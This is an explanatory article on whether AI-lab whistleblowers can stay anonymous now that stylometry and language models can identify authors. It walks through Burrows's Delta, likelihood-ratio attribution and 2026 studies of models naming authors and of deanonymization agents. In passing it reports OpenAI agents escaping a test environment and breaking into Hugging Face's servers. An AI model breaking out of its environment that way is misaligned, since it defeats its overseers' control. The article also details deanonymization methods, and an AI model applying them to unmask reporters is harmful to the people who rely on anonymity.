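# Can whistleblowers inside AI labs stay anonymous when AI can identify authors by their writing?

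## Why would AI lab staff report anonymously, and who might try to identify them?

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation where they work or used to work. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, staff often learn of a danger well before outsiders do, because they see how a model behaved in a test or hear what a manager decided to do about it. Some want to report what they know anonymously. Leaving their name off protects them less than it used to, because language models (the AI systems these companies build) can now often identify who wrote an unsigned text, for a few cents to a few dollars. Researchers call this task authorship attribution, and it can rely on a text's style, its content or both.

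People use the word "anonymous" for three different arrangements. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows but promises not to tell others. A pseudonymous account posts over time under a lasting invented name. Confidentiality fails if the recipient breaks the promise, or if a thief or a court obtains the recipient's files. Anonymity can fail if someone works out from the text who wrote it. The same can happen to a pseudonymous account, and each new post gives the reader more writing to analyze.

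### Four routes, and who reads the words

An employee with a concern can take it to an internal channel, a regulator, a journalist or the public. The route affects who sees the concern in the employee's own words, and therefore who could use authorship attribution to try to identify them.

An internal report may go to a manager, a compliance team, a hotline or a committee of the board. The people who handle it usually read the writer's words in full, and their company already stores years of the writer's emails and chat messages. Internal warnings also don't always lead to changes. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives sent to OpenAI on 29 October 2026. Citing the New York Times, the members wrote that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of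 the newest models in testing, months before OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

When an employee reports to a regulator, officials see the text but the company doesn't necessarily. The company may learn the substance once the agency starts asking questions, and it will learn the wording if an official quotes or forwards the original.

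Journalists generally want to know whom they are quoting, so they usually know a source's name and keep it confidential. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. The journalist reads everything a source writes, but the employer and the public may see only a paraphrase and a sentence or two of quotation, unless the outlet publishes a whole document.

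A pseudonymous post goes to everybody at once, employer included, in the writer's own words and for as long as copies survive.

Staff can also use any of these routes through an intermediary, a person or body (such as a lawyer) that passes on the substance of a report without the writer's identity or wording. Only the intermediary then holds the original text.

### Why staff want cover

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, had to choose between signing a lifelong non-disparagement agreement (a promise never to criticise the company) and risking nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that he refused to sign and that OpenAI backed down once the press covered the story. Such terms give former staff a financial reason to report anonymously,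 because a company can only enforce a promise of silence against a critic it can identify. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the pressure also reached people still at the company, describing a "chilling effect" on those trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most kinds of work).

Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former lab employees who put their case in an open letter on 4 June 2024. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies responsible, and that ordinary whistleblower protections did little for them because those protections centre on illegal acts. They asked the labs to commit to four principles:

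- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits;
- to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support open criticism, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

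The word "verifiably" presumably means that staff should be able to check for themselves that nobody can trace a report, rather than rely on a promise. A channel could pass such a check on names and network addresses and still deliver the reporter's full text to someone who could use a language model to identify them by their writing.

Four of the five signers who still worked at a lab withheld their names, compared with two of the eight who had left. Thirteen people is a very small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if current staff have the most to lose.

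The obvious reason to report anonymously is fear of being fired, and it is hard for outsiders to establish why someone was fired. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An employee who doubts she could prove retaliation has good reason to hide her name from her employer.

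A larger dispute followed in the autumn of 2026. That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

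OpenAI said in a public statement, reproduced in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), that a thorough investigation had found that the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

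The researchers tell it differently. In their own letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Each also gave an account of the particulars:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
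- Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and the IT department had not acted. When she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep the reasoning of AI models open to monitoring. He said senior people knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, quotes him as saying OpenAI had lost trust in him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

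They also denied leaking details of the design of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site, and said they did not know who had.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version, as do Koch and his co-authors, who campaign for whistleblowers. The case is not an example of a failed anonymous report, because none of the three had hidden their identity from the people they worked with, and there is no public sign that anyone used writing style to find them. It is relevant to the employees who remain. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal in September can end a career in October, nobody at the company knows what is allowed. If employees see it that way, even one who believes a conversation is allowed has reason to keep her name out of it. The House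 Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

### What companies may fairly protect

A lab may have a good reason to look for the source of a leak. Its model designs are valuable to competitors and foreign states, and insiders sometimes steal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the firings came after an OpenAI engineer was arrested for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. It also reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, which, if true, would be serious whatever their motive.

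In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter, distinguishes risk-related concerns from trade secrets. A risk-related concern is an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it, while a trade secret would let another organisation copy the system. Confidential information is broader than trade secrets and includes anything non-public, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. By these definitions, an employee can often state a concern by revealing confidential information but no trade secrets. The 2024 signers conceded that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should raise concerns there first.

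Real leaks do not always fit one category. The Astra story concerned a technique that might make a model harder to monitor, so one reader could see a safety warning where another saw a leaked design secret. Outsiders may not be able to classify a leak at all. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for alleged leaking, but Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was not clear what information the two had leaked. Companies use the same methods to find spies and whistleblowers, and will often start looking before they know which kind of leaker they have.

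### Who might investigate

The employer is by far the best equipped to identify a whistleblower. It has a large body of writing by every staff member, and access logs that show who opened which document or channel and when. It can interview people and ask for their devices, including personal phones if the reports about the Signal chats are right. OpenAI also reportedly has a tool for finding leakers.

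Colleagues usually have no access to logs, but they know who attended the relevant meetings and who has been making the same complaint in the same words for months. Even a colleague who isn't trying to identify the source can raise suspicion by remarking over lunch that a leaked paragraph "sounds like" someone.

Outsiders include rival companies, online sleuths and anyone else with a subscription to a language model. They see only published text and can compare it only with public writing. There can be a lot of public writing by safety researchers, since many publish papers and post under their own names. Unlike the employer, outsiders don't know who had access to what.

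The same government agency may receive one report and investigate the source of another. Governments can use legal process to compel a phone company, an online platform or the lab to hand over records that no private outsider could get.

### Candidate pool, precision and recall

The candidate pool is the set of people who could have written a text, given what the investigator already knows, so it is often smaller for an employer than for an outsider. Suppose a lab with 4,000 employees receives an anonymous report. If the report reveals nothing about its author's position, the pool is all 4,000. If it mentions a decision recorded in notes that only 20 people opened, the pool is 20 for anyone with the access log, which the employer has and an outsider usually doesn't.

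Suppose the investigator has a writing-style test that always flags the true author but also wrongly flags one in every hundred other people. If the investigator tests the whole company, the test flags the author and about 40 innocent colleagues, so each flagged person has roughly a 2% chance of being the author. If the investigator tests only the pool of 20, it flags the author and, on average, about 0.2 innocent colleagues, so a flagged person is the author about 84% of the time. This difference comes entirely from using the access log to narrow the pool.

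Two further measures describe how well an investigator does over many cases. Precision is the share of their guesses that are right, and recall is the share of all the anonymous authors that they correctly identify. Suppose 100 people each write one anonymous report. The investigator names a suspect for 40 of the reports and is right about 30. Precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and recall is 30 out of 100, or 30%. A more cautious investigator might name only 10 suspects and be right about 9, which raises precision to 90% but cuts recall to 9%.

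For someone deciding whether to report, recall is the better guide to their own risk, at least if their case resembles the others. Precision matters more for bystanders. In the first example, ten reports end with the wrong person under suspicion. But low precision gives the reporter little protection, because an employer can act without being certain of one name. With a shortlist of five, it can read those people's logs and call them in for interviews.

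## How does writing style identify an author?

Before language models, someone trying to match an unsigned report to one of its possible authors would have used stylometry, the measurement of writing style. Stylometry relies on small habits, such as the choice between "since" and "because", an example the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives in his blog post *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). The two words are nearly interchangeable, and people use them in different proportions. The ratio in a text is therefore very weak evidence of who wrote it, but a large number of such ratios form a profile.

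### Turning a text into numbers

The investigator first chooses which features to count. The classic choice is function words, which are grammatical words such as "the", "of", "by" and "which". Everybody uses them constantly and mostly without thinking, and their rates depend much less on the subject than the rates of nouns and verbs do. They are a style cue, a clue in how something is said. A word like "deployment" is mainly a content cue, a clue in what is said, because anyone complaining about a deployment would use it often.

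Investigators have also counted punctuation marks, sentence lengths, misspellings, parts of speech, and short runs of characters such as "ing" or "n't", which capture word endings, contractions and spelling habits. *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments* (Overdorf and Greenstadt, 2016) used Writeprints, a standard collection that combines most of these features.

Next, the investigator converts the counts into rates, usually per thousand words, so that texts of different lengths can be compared. The investigator then puts the rates on a common scale, because otherwise a very frequent word like "the" would outweigh a less frequent one like "because". With the scaled rates, the investigator can calculate how much the unsigned text differs from each candidate's known writing.

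### Burrows's Delta by hand

The literary scholar John Burrows published one of the most widely used versions of this calculation in 2002. For each word, the investigator computes a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the word's rate in the text lies above or below its average in a collection of texts. The standard deviation measures how much the rate varies across the collection.

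z = (rate in the text − average rate) ÷ standard deviation

Burrows's Delta is the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts. If z₁, z₂ and so on belong to the unsigned text, and z₁′, z₂′ and so on to a candidate's writing, then for n words

Δ = (|z₁ − z₁′| + |z₂ − z₂′| + … + |zₙ − zₙ′|) ÷ n

A lower Delta means a closer match. Burrows used 150 words, and *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* explains that the z-scores gave them equal weight despite their very different frequencies.

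Suppose an unsigned report of 5,000 words contains "the" 260 times, "because" 13 times and "which" 18 times, or 52, 2.6 and 3.6 times per thousand words. The candidates are Ana and Ben. If the average rate of "the" in the collection is 60 per thousand words, with a standard deviation of 10, the report's z-score for "the" is −0.8. Ana uses it 57 times per thousand words, which gives her a z-score of −0.3, and Ben uses it 67 times, which gives him +0.7. The report is therefore 0.5 away from Ana and 1.5 away from Ben for this word.

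The calculation for the other two words can be shorter. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) point out in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* that the average cancels when one z-score is subtracted from another, so the difference in rates only needs to be divided by the standard deviation.

| Word | Standard deviation | Report | Ana | Ben | Distance to Ana | Distance to Ben |
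|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10 | 52 | 57 | 67 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| because | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| which | 1 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| **Delta (mean)** | | | | | **0.67** | **1.27** |

Ana is the closer match overall, although Ben is closer on "which". Ben's rate differs from the report's by 15 uses per thousand words for "the" and only 1 for "because", but the difference in "because" counts for more, since its rate normally varies so little.

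Margins in real cases can be much thinner. The tutorial *Introduction to stylometry with Python* applies Delta, using 30 common words, to number 64 of the Federalist Papers, a series of American political essays from the 1780s. Historians agree that John Jay wrote it, because a draft turned up among his papers. Jay gets the lowest Delta, at 1.535, but a group of essays he did not write comes second, at 1.537. Delta ranks the candidates without giving the probability that the top one is right, and an investigator who looked only at the ranking would not know how weak this match was.

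### From two suspects to 100,000

Forty years before Delta, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) used the same essays to develop a method that does produce odds. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay had published 77 of the essays anonymously in newspapers in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison later both claimed to have written the same 12. Mosteller and Wallace's paper, *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to settle the dispute by counting words.

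Hamilton and Madison wrote very similarly. Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59, so sentence length couldn't distinguish them. The word "upon" was much more useful, because Hamilton used it about 3 times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000. Mosteller and Wallace avoided words like "war", whose rate varied with the topic. They began with 165 candidate words and ended up with 30.

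For each word, they calculated a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one person wrote the text than if someone else did. In their example, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words, Madison uses it 0.5 times, and it appears four times in a disputed essay of 2,000 words. The standard formula for counts of rare events gives four uses a probability of 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the essay and 0.0153 if Madison did, so the likelihood ratio is about 10 in Madison's favour. Multiplying the ratios for all the words gives the strength of the combined evidence if the words vary independently, which is only roughly true.

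The investigator then has to combine the likelihood ratio with what they believed beforehand. A historian who started out favouring Hamilton by 999 to 1 should still favour him by about 100 to 1 after seeing those four uses of "also". A small candidate pool is dangerous for a whistleblower because the investigator starts with higher odds on each candidate and so needs less evidence from the writing.

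Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed essays. The evidence was weakest for number 55, with odds of 80 to 1 after they corrected for the method's tendency to exaggerate, and next weakest for number 56, at 800 to 1. To their surprise, the dullest and most frequent words distinguished the two men best. They also advised readers not to take enormous odds literally, since no formula accounts for an arithmetic mistake or the chance that Madison had heavily rewritten Hamilton's drafts. Some later stylometric studies suggest that the two men co-wrote more of the essays than anyone had thought.

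That was a choice between two people, with plenty of text from both. For decades afterwards, researchers who relied on style alone worked with at most a few hundred candidates. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) tested 100,000 bloggers. The researchers removed about three posts from one blog, treated them as anonymous and had a program rank all the bloggers as possible authors. The program compared about 1,200 features of the writing, selected to reveal as little as possible about its topic.

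The top-ranked blogger was the true author 20% of the time, where a random guess would be right once in 100,000 tries. In 35% of cases, the author was in the top 20. When the researchers let the program decline to answer if the match was weak, precision rose from 20% to over 80%, while recall halved to about 10%, which is about 10,000 people in a collection that size.

These results are from 2012, and two features of the test made identification easier. The true author was always among the 100,000, and the anonymous posts came from the same blog as the known ones. In a harder test, the program had to find one of a person's blogs from the text of another. The researchers used about 2,000 pairs of blogs, each pair listed on its owner's Google profile, and accuracy fell to about 12%. Even so, Narayanan and colleagues warned that whistleblowers might be identified unless they disguised their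 style.

### Letting a neural network choose the features

In all these studies, people chose what to count. Later researchers instead used a neural network, a program that learns from examples. The network converts a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that act as the text's coordinates. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) describes the usual training. Researchers give the network pairs of documents, some by one author and some by two, and adjust it so that texts by the same author end up closer together than texts by different authors. If the training includes enough different writers, the network can also place texts by writers who weren't included. An investigator can then measure the distance between an unsigned report and each suspect's writing, much as with Delta.

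If one training document is about gardening and the other about football, the network can learn to tell their authors apart by topic instead of style. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes how to prevent this by drawing the different-author examples from the same conversation, so that topic no longer separates them. Embeddings are also harder to explain than older methods such as Delta, which lets an investigator list how much each word contributed to a match. Nobody can do that directly with the numbers in an embedding.

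### With a list, without a list, or one suspect

How hard it is to identify an author depends on what the investigator starts with. In closed-set attribution, the investigator has a list of suspects and assumes the author is on it. The program only has to find the best match, so it always names someone. Overdorf and Greenstadt point out that if such a system compared a text with emails from ten White House staffers, it would pick one of them even if none had written it. A company could misidentify an author in the same way if it tested only the people it already distrusted.

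A more careful investigator allows that the list may be incomplete. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) calls this open-set attribution. The program then needs a way to answer "none of these", and somebody has to decide how close a match must be before it counts. Somebody must also make that decision in verification, where there is a single suspect and the program judges whether the same person wrote both texts.

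Sometimes the investigator has no list of possible authors. They then have to work out who might have written the text and find samples of those people's writing before they can compare styles.

### Why accuracy falls

Short texts are harder to attribute because each word has a larger effect on the rates. In the example above, the report had 5,000 words, so one extra "because" would change its rate by 0.2 per thousand. In a 500-word report, it would change the rate by 2 per thousand, or four standard deviations. That could move Delta by as much as 1.33, more than twice the difference between Ana and Ben. Having more of the suspect's known writing also makes identification more accurate. In the 2012 blog study, bloggers had 20 known posts on average, and accuracy rose from 20% to between 30% and 35% for those with 40 to 50.

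A change of topic can mislead even a method that is meant to ignore topic. Wen and colleagues built a deliberately difficult test from Guardian opinion articles, in which matching pairs were by one author on different topics and non-matching pairs were by different authors on the same topic. They asked several language models which pairs matched. In one set, 25% of the pairs were matches. Only about 46% of the pairs GPT-4-turbo picked were real matches, and only 17% of those another model, Kimi, picked, which is worse than guessing. Newer models have long since replaced both, but the test shows how easily a model can mistake a shared topic for a shared author. A model could make the same mistake with two colleagues who complain about the same failed safety test.

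The best evidence on genre comes from Overdorf and Greenstadt, who collected writing by people who blogged and tweeted, or tweeted and commented on Reddit. They divided it into 500-word pieces and tried to pick the author of each from up to 50 candidates. Accuracy was 83.5% when the known and unknown texts came from the same medium and 34.3% when they came from different media.

By Overdorf and Greenstadt's measure, the style of a person's blog differed from that of their own tweets nearly four times as much as one half of the blog differed from the other. Tweets sent from a phone and tweets sent from a desktop computer were far more alike, and accuracy in identifying authors hardly dropped between them. When the researchers ignored the features that changed most from one medium to another, which were also the ones that best told people apart, accuracy fell further.

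The researchers had more success with other fixes. They raised accuracy across media to as much as 70% by combining the results for many pieces of text and adding unrelated writers' texts from the second medium to the training data. This mostly helps identify someone who has written a lot, such as the owner of a pseudonymous account, and helps much less with someone who has written one short report. The researchers also tested their methods on three pseudonymous accounts whose owners had already come forward, with ten candidates for each. For a parody blog called Fake Steve Jobs, the basic method attributed 70% of the pieces correctly, and combining the pieces raised this to 100%. For the Twitter account of a novelist writing under a new name, no method got above 5%.

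None of these tests compared workplace chat with a formal complaint, as an employer might well have to. The two seem to differ at least as much as a blog and a tweet. Someone who types "lol this eval is so broken" to a teammate will write to a regulator in longer sentences, with fewer contractions and perhaps a lawyer's edits. I therefore expect accuracy to fall sharply if the employer has only the suspect's chat messages, and less if it also has formal memos the suspect wrote.

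### What an investigator used to need

Until recently, few people could do any of this, partly because it took expertise. Someone had to choose which features to measure, and *Introduction to stylometry with Python* calls even the number of words to count "something of a dark art". Bad choices could cause serious errors. Mosteller and Wallace found that replacing one plausible formula for word counts with another changed the odds on who wrote a single essay by a factor of 22,000. In a simpler version of their analysis, they chose words using half of the known essays and tested them on the other half. The gap between the two authors shrank from 6.9 standard deviations to 4.5, so anyone who skipped the test would have been badly overconfident. The work was also laborious. Mosteller and Wallace had computer programs to count the words but still thanked about 30 people for calculations and other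 help. As late as 2016, Overdorf and Greenstadt stopped at 50 candidate authors because larger tests needed too much computing.

Another obstacle was getting enough writing by each author. Mosteller and Wallace had about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison, and still considered this surprisingly little for most purposes. Overdorf and Greenstadt collected writing from thousands of people who had both a blog and a Twitter account, but only about 200 had written the 10,000 words on each that the study required.

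The last requirement, a list of suspects, made a large difference in a recent experiment. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave a language model news articles without their authors' names and had it search the web for 20 people who might have written each one. The true author was among the 20 in only 1.2% of cases. When the researchers first gave the model a database of possible authors with samples of their writing, the figure rose to 78.1%, even though they had deliberately left some authors out of the database.

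## What can a language model work out from an anonymous text?

Other work from 2026 found two ways to identify an author without a list of suspects, although Zhang and Zhang's experiment suggests that an investigator can do very little without one. Language models are trained on a huge amount of public writing, and the newest can sometimes name the author of an unsigned text from memory. This works best on people who have written a lot in public. A model that can search the web or a database can also collect the facts a person inadvertently reveals and look for someone who fits them. This works best on people who have revealed a lot about themselves, even under an invented name.

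### Naming an author from memory

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of her own unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, and asked who wrote them. Claude named her. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), she reports the same answer for a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. Piper had not turned on the model's memory of earlier chats, and a friend who ran the tests on his own computer also got her name. OpenAI's and Google's models mostly guessed other writers.

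Claude did worse on Piper's friends. It could not name the ones who publish little under their own names. But when she gave it messages one friend had written in an online chat group, it guessed two other members of the group, one of them Piper. She thinks people pick up habits of style from their friends.

A little-known blogger soon repeated the test. The post *Claude knows who you are* (2026) describes how the model named the blogger from two paragraphs about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move, a subject the blogger had hardly ever mentioned online. It worked about 90% of the time on the first day and about 15% on the next, and some other people who tried it on themselves got the wrong name. Stories like these show that a model can identify an author from their writing, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, partly because people who are correctly named have more reason to write about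 it.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, used 18,677 texts to measure how often a model could name a text's author. They gave the model each text separately and asked for the author's name, a confidence level between 0 and 1, and its evidence. The model had no web access, tools, list of candidates or other writing samples. The researchers also avoided chat apps, which can pass on details about the user. In an early run, a coding tool had given the model the account owner's email address, and the model quoted it when naming the author.

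A model could pass such a test by memorising texts with their authors' names. To prevent this, the researchers used only texts that had never been public with a name attached, or that appeared online after 22 September 2026, too late to be in the strongest models' training data.

The largest set was 15,136 peer reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Peer reviewers judge whether a paper deserves publication, and at ICML they are anonymous. The organisers never published these reviews or the names of the 3,342 people who wrote them. One of the paper's authors, Hal Daumé III, had co-chaired the conference's programme. He ran the tests himself, under ethics approval, and did not share the reviews with his co-authors.

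Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. These figures count a name as correct even if the model abbreviated the first name or left out a middle name. With exact matching, Fable's score falls to 50%. The program in the 2012 blog study was given samples of each candidate's writing, but these models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

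Accuracy varied a lot with the kind of text. Fable named at least one author for 46% of 120 new research papers and the writer for 32% of 206 short stories and novel excerpts. It did worst on 1,559 public reviews from journals outside machine learning, naming the reviewer for 21%. A detector had labelled about half of these reviews as written by AI, and Fable's accuracy on the rest was 39%. All the tests on human authors cost roughly $2,700 for more than 90,000 answers, or about 3 cents each, although this estimate leaves out some runs.

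### Reddit users, short texts and confident answers

A model can learn the style of someone who posts under an invented name without learning the person's real name. Desai and colleagues collected 1,258 comments of at least 200 words from 32 Reddit forums, most technical or academic, and asked Fable for each writer's username. They left out comments that contained the username or linked to the writer's own pages. Fable was right 31% of the time, and its accuracy depended heavily on how active the user had been in that forum over an earlier 12-month period.

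| User's posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Fable also did better in some forums than in others. It named the writers of 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. The overall figure is a share of comments, so it gives more weight to the most active users and overstates the risk to a typical user. Fable named 26% of the 860 users at least once.

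These results show that a model can connect a new comment to the account that posted it. The researchers did not test whether it can connect an account opened for a single post to the same person's older account. It could probably do so sometimes, because the person's habits would be the same in both, but people may write differently when they are trying to hide.

Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable identified who wrote 14% of the 29 stories under 500 words and 43% of the 30 stories over 4,000 words. The long stories may include more work by established novelists, which could explain part of the difference. Six researchers also contributed a second set of private reviews. Fable identified who wrote 68% of the ordinary reviews but only 31% of the meta-reviews, which are much shorter. This comparison is also imperfect, because only two of the six had written any meta-reviews. Still,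 Piper's 125 words show that a short text can be enough when the model's training data includes a lot of the writer's work.

A model is much more useful to an investigator if its confidence shows which of its guesses are likely to be right. Across the stories, papers, public reviews and Reddit comments, Fable was right 27% of the time, so an investigator who accepted every answer would get a wrong name for about 73 of every 100 texts. But Fable reported a confidence of 25% or more for only a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. An investigator who accepted only those answers would get about 22 correct names and 3 wrong ones per 100 texts, losing a fifth of the correct names but avoiding nearly all the wrong ones.

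Weaker models are more dangerous to innocent people. DeepSeek's model gave a confidence of at least 25% for 72% of its answers, but only 7% of those answers were right. A manager who pasted a report into any available chatbot might get a confident answer that was almost certainly wrong.

An investigator can also ask the same question several times and accept only unanimous answers. When the researchers ran Fable five times on 1,240 of the Reddit comments, it gave the same username every time for 404 of them, and 310 of those answers were correct. That is a precision of 77% and a recall of 25%.

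### Familiarity

A model can most likely identify some people and not others because it saw more of their writing in training. The companies do not publish their training data, so Desai and colleagues measured this indirectly, through the model's familiarity with each person. They gave the model only the person's name or username, asked it to rate how well it knew them from 0 to 3, and averaged two ratings.

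A model's familiarity with a writer predicted very well whether it could name them. Fable named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0 for familiarity, and it named the writers of 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's familiarity ratings predicted success better than users' activity did. In a random pair of accounts, one that the model identified and one that it didn't, the identified account had the higher familiarity rating 89% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for activity was 78%, and chance would give 50%. One model's ratings also predicted how well another model would do, as one would expect if both had learned from much the same public text.

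Professional standing is a much weaker guide to who can be identified. Among the ICML reviewers, how often Fable identified a person had a correlation of only 0.13 with the number of papers they had published and 0.11 with their citations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The best proxy for familiarity was how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a large public collection of web text, and its correlation was only 0.31. A junior researcher who posts constantly could therefore be easier to identify than a senior one with a long list of publications.

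More reasoning can also help a model identify writers it knows less well. Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. The researchers tested different settings on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. For accounts that Fable rated very familiar, accuracy stayed close to 90% whatever the setting. For those it knew only a little, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. There were only 19 such accounts, and the paper gives the higher figure as 44% in one place, so the size of the gain is uncertain. For unfamiliar accounts, accuracy rose from zero to 8% at the highest setting.

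New models have also made more writers identifiable. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 17% of the Reddit comments, and Fable, released less than two months later, identified 31%. Even if no available model can identify a whistleblower when they send a report, a later one might, because the recipient can keep the text and try again.

A model that knows someone's style can also imitate it. For each account, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 the username and a forum, had it write two comments in that user's style, and then asked it who had written them. Opus attributed at least one imitation to the intended user for 45% of the 166 accounts that it rated familiar and had identified from real comments. It almost never did so for accounts it didn't know. A malicious colleague could frame a well-known critic inside the company by having a model write a leak in the critic's style. An employer who asked a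 model who wrote the leak might then get the critic's name.

### Searching for someone who fits

A model can't name an author from memory if it wasn't trained on that person's writing. An investigator can then use the facts in the text instead. A comment that mentions a city, a former employer and an unusual hobby may fit only one person, but checking the possibilities by hand could take hours.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (large language models), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (February 2026) automated the work of finding the person behind an anonymous text or account. They tested their method on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers knew who these users were because all of them had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised what each user had revealed in their comments and removed names, links and other direct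 identifiers. An AI agent then used the summary to search the web for the person.

The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Its recall was 67% and its precision 90%. Each search cost between $1 and $4. The researchers did not publish their prompts or the agent itself.

Two smaller tests on Reddit show how much identification depends on what people reveal. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics, and 72% of the guesses it made were correct. It identified only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, though 90% of the guesses it made were correct. Many people in the second group had discussed software engineering in general terms without mentioning their employers or projects.

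In all these tests, the researchers anonymized people who were already identifiable. They also tried the agent on people whose names had never been published. Anthropic had released transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, with some details removed to protect them. The researchers chose 33 who talked about their past research, and the agent seems to have named 9 of them correctly and 2 incorrectly. These numbers are less certain because the researchers had no answer key and judged the matches by hand. This test comes closest to a whistleblower's situation, since the scientists were describing specific work to an interviewer and someone had already tried to hide who they were.

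### The four stages

A web agent does everything at once, so it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from the model and how much from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that works on a fixed database in four stages.

1. Extract: a model reads a person's posts and writes a short profile, with details such as their job, location, interests and opinions.
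2. Search: another program turns each profile into an embedding, the kind of list of numbers described earlier. Here the embedding mainly captures what the profile is about. The program then finds the candidates whose numbers are closest.
3. Reason: a model compares the closest candidates with the person and picks the best match, or none. In the main test, a cheap model chose from the top 100, and a more capable one checked its choice.
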